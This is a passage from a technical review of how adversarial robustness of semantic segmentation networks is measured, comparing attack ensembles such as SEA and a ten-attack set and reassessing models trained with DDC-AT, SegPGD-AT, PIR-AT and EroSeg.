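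This agreement depended on using several attacks. ALMA prox often failed on the half-perturbed models, so its results alone would have suggested that those models were hard to break, contradicting the fixed-budget test. Including DAG's results removed the contradiction.

When Halmosi and Jelasity lowered the required share of wrong pixels from 99% to 90%, the broad ranking did not change. DDC-AT still showed minimal robustness, and the CIRA+ and PGD models did better. But this was a weak test because the attacks still aimed for 99%, so the curve could change only because of runs that had ended with between 90% and 99% of pixels wrong. Attacks that aimed for 90% from the start might have given a different ranking.

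### Choosing between them

For ordinary models, the minimal norm is the more useful measure. They all score zero at 8/255, so a fixed-budget test can distinguish them only if the tester already knows to use budgets below 1/255. ALMA prox finds that range in one run per image, without the tester choosing a budget, and it nearly matched a sweep of budgets with SEA on the ordinary model of Croce and colleagues.

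A robust model should be evaluated at a fixed budget. SEA leaves 28.1% of the tiny model's pixels correct at 12/255, so by the bound above it must miss the 99% criterion on at least 27% of the images. Finding the minimal norms for those images requires perturbations that anyone can see, and the norms don't show how much of the map stays correct at 8/255. A tester who still wants those norms should sweep ε with APGD and, for each image, keep the smaller of the norms that APGD and ALMA prox find.

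## Combining attacks and taking the worst case

Testers can keep the better of two attacks' results for each image with fixed-budget scores as well as with norms. Each score is an upper bound on the model's robustness, so a tester who has run several attacks can report the lowest. This practice follows AutoAttack, a set of attacks on image classifiers that Croce and Hein published with APGD in 2020.

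AutoAttack consists of two versions of APGD with different losses, a minimal-perturbation attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. All four run with fixed settings, so the tester is less likely to run a weak attack by accident. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 50 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same for both. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 30% under the two combined, because at least one of them succeeds on 70 images.

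### SEA and its two versions

Croce and colleagues built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) on the same plan, but without a counterpart to Square Attack. SEA runs APGD with the shrinking budget three times, for 300 iterations each. The first two runs aim to lower pixel accuracy, the first with masked cross-entropy and the second with the Jensen-Shannon loss. The third uses the balanced masked loss to lower class-wise mIoU.

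Two different ensembles are called SEA. In their 2023 preprint, Croce and colleagues combined four losses: masked cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon loss, the masked spherical loss and SegPGD's loss. They had started with six, but found that leaving out plain cross-entropy and CosPGD's loss raised the worst-case scores by at most 0.1 points. In the published version, they replaced the masked spherical loss and SegPGD's loss with the balanced masked loss. Halmosi and colleagues tested the four-loss version. They call SegPGD's loss "balanced cross-entropy", which is easily confused with the balanced masked loss in the published version.

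### Selecting the worst result

For pixel accuracy, the selection is simple. Let $A_{nj}$ be the accuracy on image n after attack j. The tester takes the lowest value for each of the N images and averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \min_j A_{nj} \;\le\; \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} A_{nj}.$$

The right-hand side is the score of the best single attack. The two sides are equal only if one attack is at least as strong as the others on every image. For each image, the tester has to choose one whole perturbation and can't combine the effects of several. If one attack makes the model misclassify only the left half of an image and another only the right half, the worst pixel accuracy for that image is 50%, because neither perturbation does both.

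Image-wise mIoU works the same way, but class-wise mIoU does not, because it pools the pixels of all images before dividing. In an example with one class and two images, the object in image 1 has 20 pixels, and the tester must choose between attacks A and B. In image 2, both attacks leave 80 correct pixels in a union of 100.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct object pixels in image 1 | 2 | 12 |
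| False positives in image 1 | 0 | 60 |
| IoU in image 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 12/80 = 0.15 |
| IoU pooled over both images | 82/120 = 0.68 | 92/180 = 0.51 |

Attack A lowers the score of image 1 more than attack B does, but attack B lowers the pooled score much more because its 60 false positives enlarge the union for the whole test set.

The right choice also depends on the other images. Switching from A to B adds 10 pixels to the pooled intersection and 60 to the pooled union, which lowers the pooled IoU only if the IoU with A was above 10/60, or about 0.17. If the attacks had left just 5 correct pixels in image 2, the pooled IoU would be 7/120 (0.06) with A and 17/180 (0.09) with B, so A would be the better choice. Selecting by pixel accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. B makes 68 pixels of image 1 wrong and A only 18, so this method selects B in both cases.

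In the 2023 preprint, Croce and colleagues selected images by accuracy and computed class-wise mIoU from the selected images. Halmosi and colleagues selected them by the mIoU of each image. One of their results shows that this can miss the true worst case in practice. On a DeepLabV3 model for Pascal VOC, trained entirely on images perturbed by SegPGD, their ten attacks together gave a class-wise mIoU of 6.20%, while one of the ten alone gave 6.15%. The difference is tiny, but a true worst case could not be higher than the result of any one attack.

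### The greedy search

With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ ways to choose one attack per image, which is too many to try them all. For the published SEA, Croce and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. They first assign every image the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole test set. They then go through the images in random order and switch an image to another attack if that lowers the overall mIoU. They repeat this with a new order until a full round no longer lowers the mIoU, which usually takes five to ten rounds.

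The search needs only the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class, for every image and attack. To test switching an image to a different attack, it subtracts the image's old counts from the totals and adds the new ones, without running the network again.

For a single class, the search ends at the best possible selection. Let r be the pooled IoU when it stops. Since no single switch lowers r, every switch changes the intersection by at least r times the change in the union. The same inequality holds for the sum of any number of switches, so no combination of them lowers the IoU below r. With 21 classes, this argument fails, because a switch can lower the IoU of one class and raise that of another, and two switches that each raise the average might lower it together. The search may therefore miss the best selection. Its result is still an upper bound on the lowest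 achievable average, and it can't be worse than the best single attack, because the search starts there.

Most of the published SEA's improvement over the older version at 8/255 and 12/255 probably came from selecting by mIoU rather than from changing the losses. On the tiny Pascal VOC model, the older version, which used four losses and selected by accuracy, gave a class-wise mIoU of 37.0% at 8/255 and 8.1% at 12/255. The published SEA gave 34.6% and 5.5%. In the later paper, masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss, which both versions use, reached 35.2% and 6.0% without any other loss. At 4/255 the older version had the lower score, 63.8% against 64.9%, so its extra losses or some other difference in the procedure must have mattered more there.

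SEA selects perturbations separately for accuracy and for mIoU, so the two scores it reports for a model can come from different perturbations of the same images.

### What SEA gains over its best member

Croce and colleagues compared SEA with each of the three attacks it combines on six robust models. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, SEA lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.8 points more than the best single attack. The difference was 0.9 to 2.8 points at 8/255 and 0.6 to 3.6 points at 12/255. For class-wise mIoU, the largest difference was 3.8 points, on the tiny model at 8/255. On the other models, the difference was at most 1.3 points at any budget.

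They also tested the losses in pairs on the tiny model. Each cell shows pixel accuracy followed by class-wise mIoU, in per cent. The first row shows the lowest value that any single loss reached, separately for each score.

| Losses | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single loss | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 38.4 | 31.5 / 6.7 |
| Masked and balanced masked | 88.8 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 35.1 | 31.6 / 5.6 |
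| Masked and Jensen-Shannon | 88.6 / 64.9 | 72.2 / 35.2 | 29.4 / 6.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon and balanced masked | 88.8 / 64.9 | 73.0 / 34.7 | 32.6 / 5.6 |
| All three (SEA) | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

On accuracy, masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss together account for 1.7 of the 2.2 points that SEA gains at 8/255 and 2.1 of the 3.4 points at 12/255. Pairing masked cross-entropy with its balanced version, which differs only in the class weights, gains nothing at 12/255. Accuracy under the pair is even 0.1 points higher than under masked cross-entropy alone, which can't happen within one set of runs, so the figures presumably come from separate runs.

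The Jensen-Shannon loss and the balanced masked loss complement each other better. At 12/255, they leave 38.6% and 36.9% of the pixels correct when used alone and 32.6% when combined, so they must be most effective on different images.

For mIoU, the balanced masked loss is less important than its results as a single attack suggest. At 8/255, it lowers mIoU to 38.4%, compared with 40.6% for masked cross-entropy and 41.3% for the Jensen-Shannon loss. But combining masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss lowers mIoU to 35.2%, because choosing between their perturbations by mIoU makes up for the fact that neither loss is designed to lower it.

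### A set of ten attacks

Halmosi and colleagues combined the four losses of the 2023 SEA with six other attacks. Two of these use their PAdam optimiser, one with plain cross-entropy and one with the cosine loss (PAdam-Cos). The other four are minimal-perturbation attacks, rescaled to 8/255: ALMA prox, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes.

The combination was often much stronger than any single attack in it. On a PSPNet for Pascal VOC, trained on equal numbers of clean and PGD-perturbed images, the best single attack left 2.75% of the pixels correct and all ten together left 0.51%. On the two Cityscapes DeepLabV3 models that kept some robustness, the best single attack lowered image-wise mIoU to 17.15% and 23.11%, and the combination lowered it a further 1.3 points, to 15.86% and 21.82%.

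They also counted how often each attack gave the lowest mIoU on an image. The table shows these counts as percentages of images for four robust models. The two PSPNets were trained entirely on images perturbed by SegPGD, and the tiny and small models are those of Croce, Singh and Hein.

| Attack | PSPNet, Cityscapes | PSPNet, Pascal VOC | Tiny, Pascal VOC | Small, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
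| Jensen-Shannon | 14.4 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| SegPGD's loss with APGD | 10.0 | 12.3 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.6 | 20.7 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| Masked spherical | 0.6 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| PAdam with cross-entropy | 66.6 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| PAdam-Cos | 5.6 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Four minimal-perturbation attacks | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

No attack is consistently the strongest. PAdam with cross-entropy won on two thirds of the images for one model but on less than a tenth for two others. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that every attack contributes something, but their figures hardly support this for DAG and PDPGD. In the twelve distributions they show in the main paper, neither PDPGD nor either version of DAG won on more than 1% of the images. Rescaling put these attacks at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't show how they would do if they targeted a fixed budget.

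Counts of how often each attack is the strongest are less reliable for ordinary models, where several attacks can bring an image's mIoU to zero. On an ordinary PSPNet for Cityscapes, PAdam-Cos reduced the average image-wise mIoU to 0.00%, but the Jensen-Shannon attack was counted as the strongest on 46.6% of the images and PAdam-Cos on 38.8%. An average of 0.00% leaves almost no room for another attack to do better, so most of the images credited to the Jensen-Shannon attack must have been ties or close to it.

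A count of wins also doesn't measure how large they are. On the tiny model, the Jensen-Shannon attack won nearly twice as often as SegPGD's loss, yet SegPGD's loss seems to have been slightly stronger on average, with an image-wise mIoU of 13.78% against 13.92%. (The row labels in the supplement by Halmosi and colleagues contradict their main paper, and these figures assume the main paper's order.) SegPGD's loss also appears to have left the lowest accuracy of the ten on this model, 73.3%. Croce, Singh and Hein dropped this loss from the published SEA. Their older version of SEA reached a slightly lower accuracy on the tiny model at 8/255, 71.2% against 71.7%.

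### Three attacks or ten

SEA takes 900 gradient computations per image at each budget. The ten attacks take up to 3,000: 1,200 for the four SEA losses, 400 for the two PAdam attacks, 1,000 for ALMA prox and PDPGD, and up to 400 for the two versions of DAG. On full-size Cityscapes images, running all ten attacks would raise the estimated time for the validation set from 43 hours to about six days.

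AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images where earlier attacks failed to fool the model. This helps much less in segmentation, where a tester can skip an image only once every pixel is misclassified. Attacks rarely achieve this against a robust model, so every attack has to run on almost the whole test set.

On the tiny model, the ten attacks seem to have been no stronger than the published SEA. The two sets share only masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss. The model's accuracy at 8/255 was 71.84% under the ten attacks and 71.7% under SEA, although the two research groups prepared the images differently. But Croce, Singh and Hein developed SEA partly on this model, so the comparison favours their losses.

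SEA does less well on the PSPNet for Cityscapes, where PAdam with plain cross-entropy lowered the image-wise mIoU to 23.6% in 200 iterations, while the best of the four SEA losses lowered it only to 26.3% in 300. All of SEA's runs use APGD, so they share any weaknesses of that optimiser. Adding one PAdam run to SEA would take 200 gradient computations and might recover much of the benefit of the larger set. The minimal-perturbation attacks took up to 1,400 and were the strongest on at most 5% of the images in any of the twelve distributions.

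### Whether one strong attack could replace an ensemble

A better single attack can be stronger than an older ensemble. In an early experiment, Croce and colleagues attacked the tiny model at 12/255 with six losses, running APGD for 100 iterations on each without the shrinking budget. The best loss left 38.8% of the pixels correct, and all six together left 31.9%. Masked cross-entropy alone later reached 31.5% with the shrinking budget and 300 iterations, using half as many gradient computations as the six runs. Part of the older ensemble's gain had therefore only compensated for poor optimisation, as Croce and colleagues had suspected because the combined result was so far below each single one.

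The ensemble SEA lowered the figure further than the improved attack, to 28.1%. More iterations of the improved attack would probably not have closed the gap, since SEA itself hardly improves beyond 300 iterations. But adding the balanced masked loss to the other two losses, which takes 300 gradient computations, gained 1.3 points. TsallisPGD, which changes its emphasis during a single run, was also weaker than SEA.

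One successful attack is enough to show that a model is not robust. On the DDC-AT PSPNet for Pascal VOC, masked cross-entropy alone left 0.5% of the pixels correct at 2/255, and SEA lowered this only to 0.2%. A tester can start with one strong attack, stop if the score is close to zero, and use the remaining computation on models that still appear robust.

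## What stronger tests did to models reported as robust

Among models reported as robust, testers have most closely examined those trained with three adversarial training methods: DDC-AT (2020), SegPGD-AT (2022) and PIR-AT (2023). DDC-AT models lost nearly all their reported robustness under longer and better attacks. The original SegPGD-AT models were not public, but versions that another group retrained failed in the same way. PIR-AT models have held up much better, though critics dispute how robust they are.

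### DDC-AT and its three branches

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) made an early attempt to adapt adversarial training to segmentation in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. They wanted a model that worked well on both clean and perturbed images, so they made each training batch half clean and half perturbed. Later papers call this baseline PGD-AT. It is trained against BIM, which is PGD without a random start, with three steps of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.03 (about 8/255).

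DDC-AT keeps the half-clean batches but treats sensitive clean pixels separately. A pixel is sensitive if the training attack changes its predicted class. During training, the network has a main branch and an auxiliary branch that both predict classes from shared features, and a mask branch that learns to recognise sensitive pixels. The auxiliary branch learns from the sensitive pixels of clean images, and the main branch learns from all the other pixels, including every pixel of the perturbed images.

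Suppose the attack changes the model's label for a pixel at the edge of a bird from bird to background. In the clean image, this pixel goes to the auxiliary branch until the attack can no longer change its label, and then it moves to the main branch. Xu and colleagues discard the auxiliary and mask branches after training, so the finished model is no slower than an ordinary one.

They report that almost no sensitive pixels remained by the end of training. But this count depends on the three-step training attack, and a model can learn to withstand that attack without withstanding a longer one.

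For the main test, they ran BIM with the same ε and step size. The table gives the class-wise mIoU (%) of their PSPNets by number of attack steps.

| Dataset and training | Clean | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, ordinary | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Pascal VOC, PGD-AT | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| Pascal VOC, DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary | 74.6 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
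| Cityscapes, PGD-AT | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| Cityscapes, DDC-AT | 71.7 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 28.7 |

DDC-AT seemed to lose almost no mIoU on clean images and to keep at least a third of it under attack. Xu and colleagues considered six steps of BIM enough, because 10 or 20 steps changed the average mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. They also ran DeepFool, another attack designed for classifiers, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The Pascal VOC model kept an mIoU of 61.2% under DeepFool and 67.4% under Carlini and Wagner's, far more than under six steps of BIM, so these two attacks were too weak to add evidence of robustness.

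### The collapse of DDC-AT

Gu and colleagues used 100-iteration attacks to reduce an adversarially trained Cityscapes model's score to nearly zero. Croce and colleagues then showed that the Pascal VOC model fails at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. That model's pixel accuracy on clean images is 92.8%. The table gives its pixel accuracy, in per cent, after 300 iterations of each single attack and after SEA, their ensemble of three.

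| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4/255 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Croce and colleagues say that SegPGD still indicates robustness at 2/255, but this overstates the robustness of a model with only 3.9% of its pixels correct. All five columns show that the model is not robust. The better losses removed the last few points, but most of the fall must come from running a few hundred iterations instead of six. Two steps of BIM, which can change a colour value by 0.02 (about 5/255), had left an mIoU of 75.6%, whereas SEA leaves 0.1% at only 2/255.

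CosPGD's result hardly improves when the perturbation budget grows fourfold, from 2/255 to 8/255. SEA flips nearly every pixel at 2/255, so the pixels that CosPGD leaves correct at 8/255 reflect the limits of CosPGD.

Halmosi and colleagues tested all four released DDC-AT models, two for each dataset, with their set of ten attacks. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, no model classified more than 0.04% of pixels correctly. DDC-AT's only remaining advantage over ordinary training is a slightly larger minimal perturbation, which is still below one colour level.

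### SegPGD-AT and the missing models

Gu and colleagues designed SegPGD for training as well as testing. Only a few attack steps per batch are practical during training, so they reasoned that an attack that is more effective in those steps should produce a more robust model. They still left half of each batch clean, ran SegPGD on the other half and added the losses of both halves.

According to Croce and colleagues, a PSPNet trained in this way with seven attack steps had a reported mIoU of 74.5% on clean Pascal VOC images and 17.0% after 100 iterations of SegPGD at 8/255. They could not run SEA on the model because it was not public, and they warn that 17.0% could be an overestimate.

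Halmosi and colleagues therefore trained their own versions with the published code. When half the images in each training batch were clean, the PSPNet for Pascal VOC classified 0.19% of pixels correctly under the ten attacks, with an mIoU of 0.02%. The other three models, a DeepLabV3 for Pascal VOC and one of each architecture for Cityscapes, classified at most 0.01% of pixels correctly.

This is strong evidence against the method but weaker evidence about the original model. The retrained versions seem to have used three attack steps, since their configuration matched that of PGD-AT, whereas the model that scored 17.0% was trained with seven. The retrained PSPNet also scores only 51.6% mIoU on clean images. Differences in evaluation procedure explain only part of the gap to 74.5%, because the same change lowers the DDC-AT model's clean score only from 76.0% to 67.5%. The retrained model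 is probably worse than the original in other ways too.

### Half-clean and fully perturbed batches

Halmosi and colleagues also trained models on perturbed images alone. The table shows their results for PSPNet, with the percentage on clean images followed by the percentage under the ten attacks at 8/255. The mIoU is class-wise.

| Training | Pascal VOC, accuracy | Pascal VOC, mIoU | Cityscapes, accuracy | Cityscapes, mIoU |
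|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.85 / 0.00 | 68.87 / 0.00 | 93.09 / 0.00 | 66.28 / 0.00 |
| PGD, half perturbed | 91.23 / 0.51 | 66.73 / 0.06 | 92.52 / 0.03 | 61.85 / 0.04 |
| SegPGD, half perturbed | 88.19 / 0.19 | 51.59 / 0.02 | 91.77 / 0.01 | 59.71 / 0.01 |
| PGD, all perturbed | 79.26 / 39.25 | 24.31 / 5.37 | 83.83 / 51.45 | 32.74 / 16.37 |
| SegPGD, all perturbed | 79.12 / 46.15 | 23.27 / 5.88 | 83.32 / 69.84 | 31.19 / 20.29 |

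Removing the clean images from training gives the models some robustness where they otherwise have none, but it lowers clean mIoU by about 45 points on Pascal VOC and 34 on Cityscapes. On Pascal VOC, the fully adversarial models classify only about 40% of object pixels correctly even without an attack, and most of their 79% accuracy comes from the background.

SegPGD seems to be the better training attack when all the images are perturbed. On Cityscapes, the model trained with SegPGD classifies 69.84% of pixels correctly under attack, compared with 51.45% for the model trained with PGD, and their clean accuracy is almost the same. The gain on Pascal VOC is smaller.

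Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the share of perturbed images in training is the most decisive factor. Experiments by Croce and colleagues suggest that this share isn't enough by itself. They trained only on perturbed images, with ε at 4/255. One of their Pascal VOC models, trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) with two attack steps, still classified just 2.6% of pixels correctly under attacks at 4/255. With five steps the figure was 86.7%, and with two steps and 300 epochs it was 86.5%.

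Weak training attacks may have caused both failures. Croce and colleagues think adversarial training is harder for segmentation because the attack problem is harder. A few steps of PGD then produce perturbations that a model can learn to withstand while stronger ones still fool it. Clean images in the batch could make this easier by rewarding the model for staying close to an ordinary model. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

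### PIR-AT starts from a robust classifier

A segmentation model usually consists of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into a map of classes. The backbone normally starts with the weights of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the decoder starts with random weights. An ordinary ImageNet classifier is not robust, so its weights give the backbone no robustness to start with. The one that Croce and colleagues used for comparison correctly classifies 80.9% of clean images and 0.0% of images attacked at 4/255.

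PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training) instead starts from a classifier that has already undergone adversarial training. The tiny model uses a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 72.7% accuracy on clean images and 49.5% under attack at an ε of 4/255. PIR-AT then trains the whole segmentation model with five steps of PGD, plain cross-entropy and the same ε.

The table gives pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU under SEA, both as percentages. UPerNet is a decoder that combines features at several scales, and the tiny and small models differ only in backbone size.

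| PIR-AT model | Score | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | Accuracy | 90.6 | 81.5 | 50.6 | 12.9 |
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | mIoU | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet tiny | Accuracy | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet tiny | mIoU | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet small | Accuracy | 93.1 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 27.6 |
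| Pascal VOC, UPerNet small | mIoU | 76.6 | 66.0 | 36.4 | 6.2 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet tiny | Accuracy | 70.5 | 55.5 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet tiny | mIoU | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | Accuracy | 69.1 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | mIoU | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

At 4/255, the perturbation budget they were trained for, the two UPerNet models for Pascal VOC lose about four points of accuracy and ten points of mIoU. At 8/255, they lose more than half their mIoU. Croce and colleagues believe their ADE20K models are the first robust ones for that dataset, but an mIoU of about 5% at 8/255 means little of the segmentation outside the common classes is still correct. Architecture also matters a great deal, since the PSPNet's mIoU at 8/255 is a third of the tiny model's.

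### What the robust start saves

The tiny Pascal VOC model was trained for 50 epochs with five attack steps, which took as much compute as 300 epochs of ordinary training. Croce and colleagues compared it with models of the same architecture that started from an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy and class-wise mIoU under SEA, along with training compute measured in ordinary epochs.

| Start | Steps | Epochs | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 |
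|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With five steps, the ordinary start reaches about the same robustness as the robust start at 4/255 and 8/255, but after six times as many epochs, so the robust start mainly saves time on this dataset. On ADE20K, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 30.6% after 32 epochs from a robust start and 24.6% after 128 epochs from an ordinary one.

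These figures leave out the adversarial training of the classifier. Croce and colleagues don't count it because robust ImageNet classifiers can be downloaded, but that is true only for architectures someone has already adversarially trained.

### The objection to PIR-AT

Halmosi and colleagues call the PIR-AT models the best they examined but say that these models are not significantly robust. They point to the models' bias towards large objects and to the tiny model's image-wise mIoU, which is only 13.20% under the ten attacks. Small birds do vanish from the predicted maps, but this score is a poor measure of how many small objects the tiny model loses, because most of the drop already occurs under ALMA prox, which barely changes that model's predictions.

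The test budget also put PIR-AT at a disadvantage. Croce and colleagues trained it for 4/255, but Halmosi and colleagues tested it at 8/255, the budget they had trained their own models for. Neither group gives an image-wise score at 4/255. Even at 8/255, the tiny PIR-AT model classifies 53% of the object pixels correctly, compared with 9% for the PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD images. The objection is a good reason to doubt how well the model handles small objects, but it doesn't put PIR-AT in the same position as DDC-AT.

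### Whether segmentation escapes the accuracy-robustness trade-off

Image classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images when adversarial training makes them robust. Halmosi and colleagues began their study because the published segmentation models seemed to avoid this loss, which they found suspicious. Their suspicion was correct for models trained on half-clean batches, which had kept their clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness.

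The fully adversarial PSPNets show a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but much of their loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. The PIR-AT PSPNet was also trained only on perturbed images, yet its clean mIoU on Pascal VOC is 68.9%, against 23.3% for the PSPNet trained with SegPGD. It is also at least as robust, with 50.6% of its pixels correct at 8/255 under SEA, against 46.2% for the SegPGD model under the ten attacks. The two groups processed their images differently, but a 45-point gap in clean mIoU is far too large for that to explain. PIR-AT's smaller perturbation budget in training, extra attack steps and robust initialization probably all helped.

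On Pascal VOC, PIR-AT nearly avoids the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.75% for the tiny model, compared with 93.10% for an ordinary model of the same architecture. The loss is still small on object pixels alone, where accuracy is 86.39% against 88.21%.

The ADE20K results are evidence against a general exemption. The table shows UPerNet models with the tiny backbone from Croce and colleagues, in order of clean accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy and class-wise mIoU.

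| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5 / 41.1 | – | – |
| Ordinary start, 2 steps, 128 epochs | 73.4 / 36.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust start, 2 steps, 128 epochs | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 | 5.9 / 1.9 |
| Robust start, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| Robust start, 5 steps, 32 epochs | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
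| Ordinary start, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |

The main PIR-AT model scores 5 points lower than the ordinary model in clean accuracy and more than 9 points lower in mIoU, which is a loss of nearly a quarter of the ordinary model's mIoU. Among the models with a robust start, accuracy under attack rises as clean accuracy falls. The model in the last row is an exception, since it is less accurate than the one above it both with and without an attack. Poor training can therefore look like a trade-off, and better training can recover part of the loss. It is unclear why the drop is so much larger on ADE20K than on Pascal VOC, though ADE20K has more classes to confuse (151, compared with 21).

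### Robust models of 2025 and 2026

Newer training methods mostly change the attack used to generate the perturbed images. Song and colleagues compared five such attacks in January 2026, including RP-PGD from 2025 and their own EroSeg. They trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, then tested every model with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with plain PGD at 8/255, run for 10 and 20 iterations. The table gives the mIoU of DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC after training with seven attack steps.

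| Training attack | Clean | Carlini and Wagner | PGD, 10 iterations | PGD, 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.23 | 12.91 | 8.60 | 5.50 |
| PGD | 65.84 | 52.63 | 38.01 | 25.13 |
| SegPGD | 67.94 | 52.26 | 36.86 | 24.55 |
| CosPGD | 66.07 | 51.57 | 37.22 | 25.08 |
| RP-PGD | 69.28 | 52.77 | 39.06 | 26.01 |
| EroSeg | 71.49 | 54.62 | 39.88 | 26.59 |

EroSeg scores best among the trained models in every column, and its clearest advantage is on clean images. Song and colleagues report that it raises mIoU under attack from 31.53% to 34.00%, averaged over all the attacks, architectures and datasets. The 31.53% appears to be the average of the four rival methods. EroSeg's gain over RP-PGD, the best of them, is only about one percentage point.

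The tests are too weak to establish how robust any of these models are. Every trained model in the table loses 12 or 13 points when the number of PGD iterations doubles from 10 to 20, so the scores had not settled. Song and colleagues also list α as 0.001 without defining it, though it usually stands for the step size. If the test attacks used that step size, 20 steps could move a colour value by only about 5/255 from its starting point, so the attack could not use its full budget.

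EroSeg-AT's training objective adds a loss on clean images to the loss on perturbed ones, as PGD-AT and DDC-AT did. The paper uses the same symbol for the weight between these two losses and for EroSeg's weight on object pixels, so the weight on clean images is unclear. EroSeg-AT could therefore share the weakness of the earlier models trained half on clean images, and SEA would probably reveal it. Even if SEA did not lower EroSeg-AT's reported 26.59%, that would still be below the 34.6% that the tiny PIR-AT model scores under SEA at the same budget, although the PIR-AT model has a newer architecture.

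## How strong the attacks in benchmarks and papers are

DDC-AT seemed robust because its developers relied on a six-step attack. Weak tests are also common in studies that don't propose a defense. Researchers have used attacks that stop too early or take steps of the wrong size to rank ordinary architectures, compare new attacks with old ones and build large benchmarks.

### The first ranking of architectures

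In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) investigated which networks resist attacks without special training. They reported results for nine networks on 346 Pascal VOC images and six networks on the Cityscapes validation set. They recommended that developers of safety-critical systems prefer the most robust networks.

They ran FGSM and an iterative version of it with a step size of one colour level, along with a variant of each that pushes every pixel towards the class the model considers least likely. With ε in colour levels, the number of iterations was

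$$\min\big(\varepsilon + 4,\ \lceil 1.25\,\varepsilon \rceil\big),$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This rule came from work on image classifiers. It gives ten iterations at 8/255, two at 1/255 and only one at 0.5/255 or 0.25/255. With one iteration the iterative attack is just FGSM, and the two attacks have identical scores at those budgets.

At a budget of 1/255, the second iteration usually made the attack weaker. The first iteration moves each colour value to the edge of the budget, as FGSM does. The second leaves it there or, if the gradient has changed sign, moves it back to where it started. On eight of the nine Pascal VOC networks, the iterative attack left a higher mIoU than FGSM. For Deeplab v2 with a VGG backbone, mIoU was 40.3% under the iterative attack and 31.7% under FGSM. Keeping the more damaging of the two perturbations for each image would have prevented most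 of this loss of strength.

Iterative FGSM was also weaker than FGSM on Cityscapes at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255, PSPNet's mIoU was 2.8% after one step of FGSM and 5.7% after 20 smaller steps of iterative FGSM. Arnab and colleagues had not expected this and suspected it was due to a property of the dataset. Whatever the cause, both attacks choose from the same permitted perturbations, so the iterative attack had missed stronger ones.

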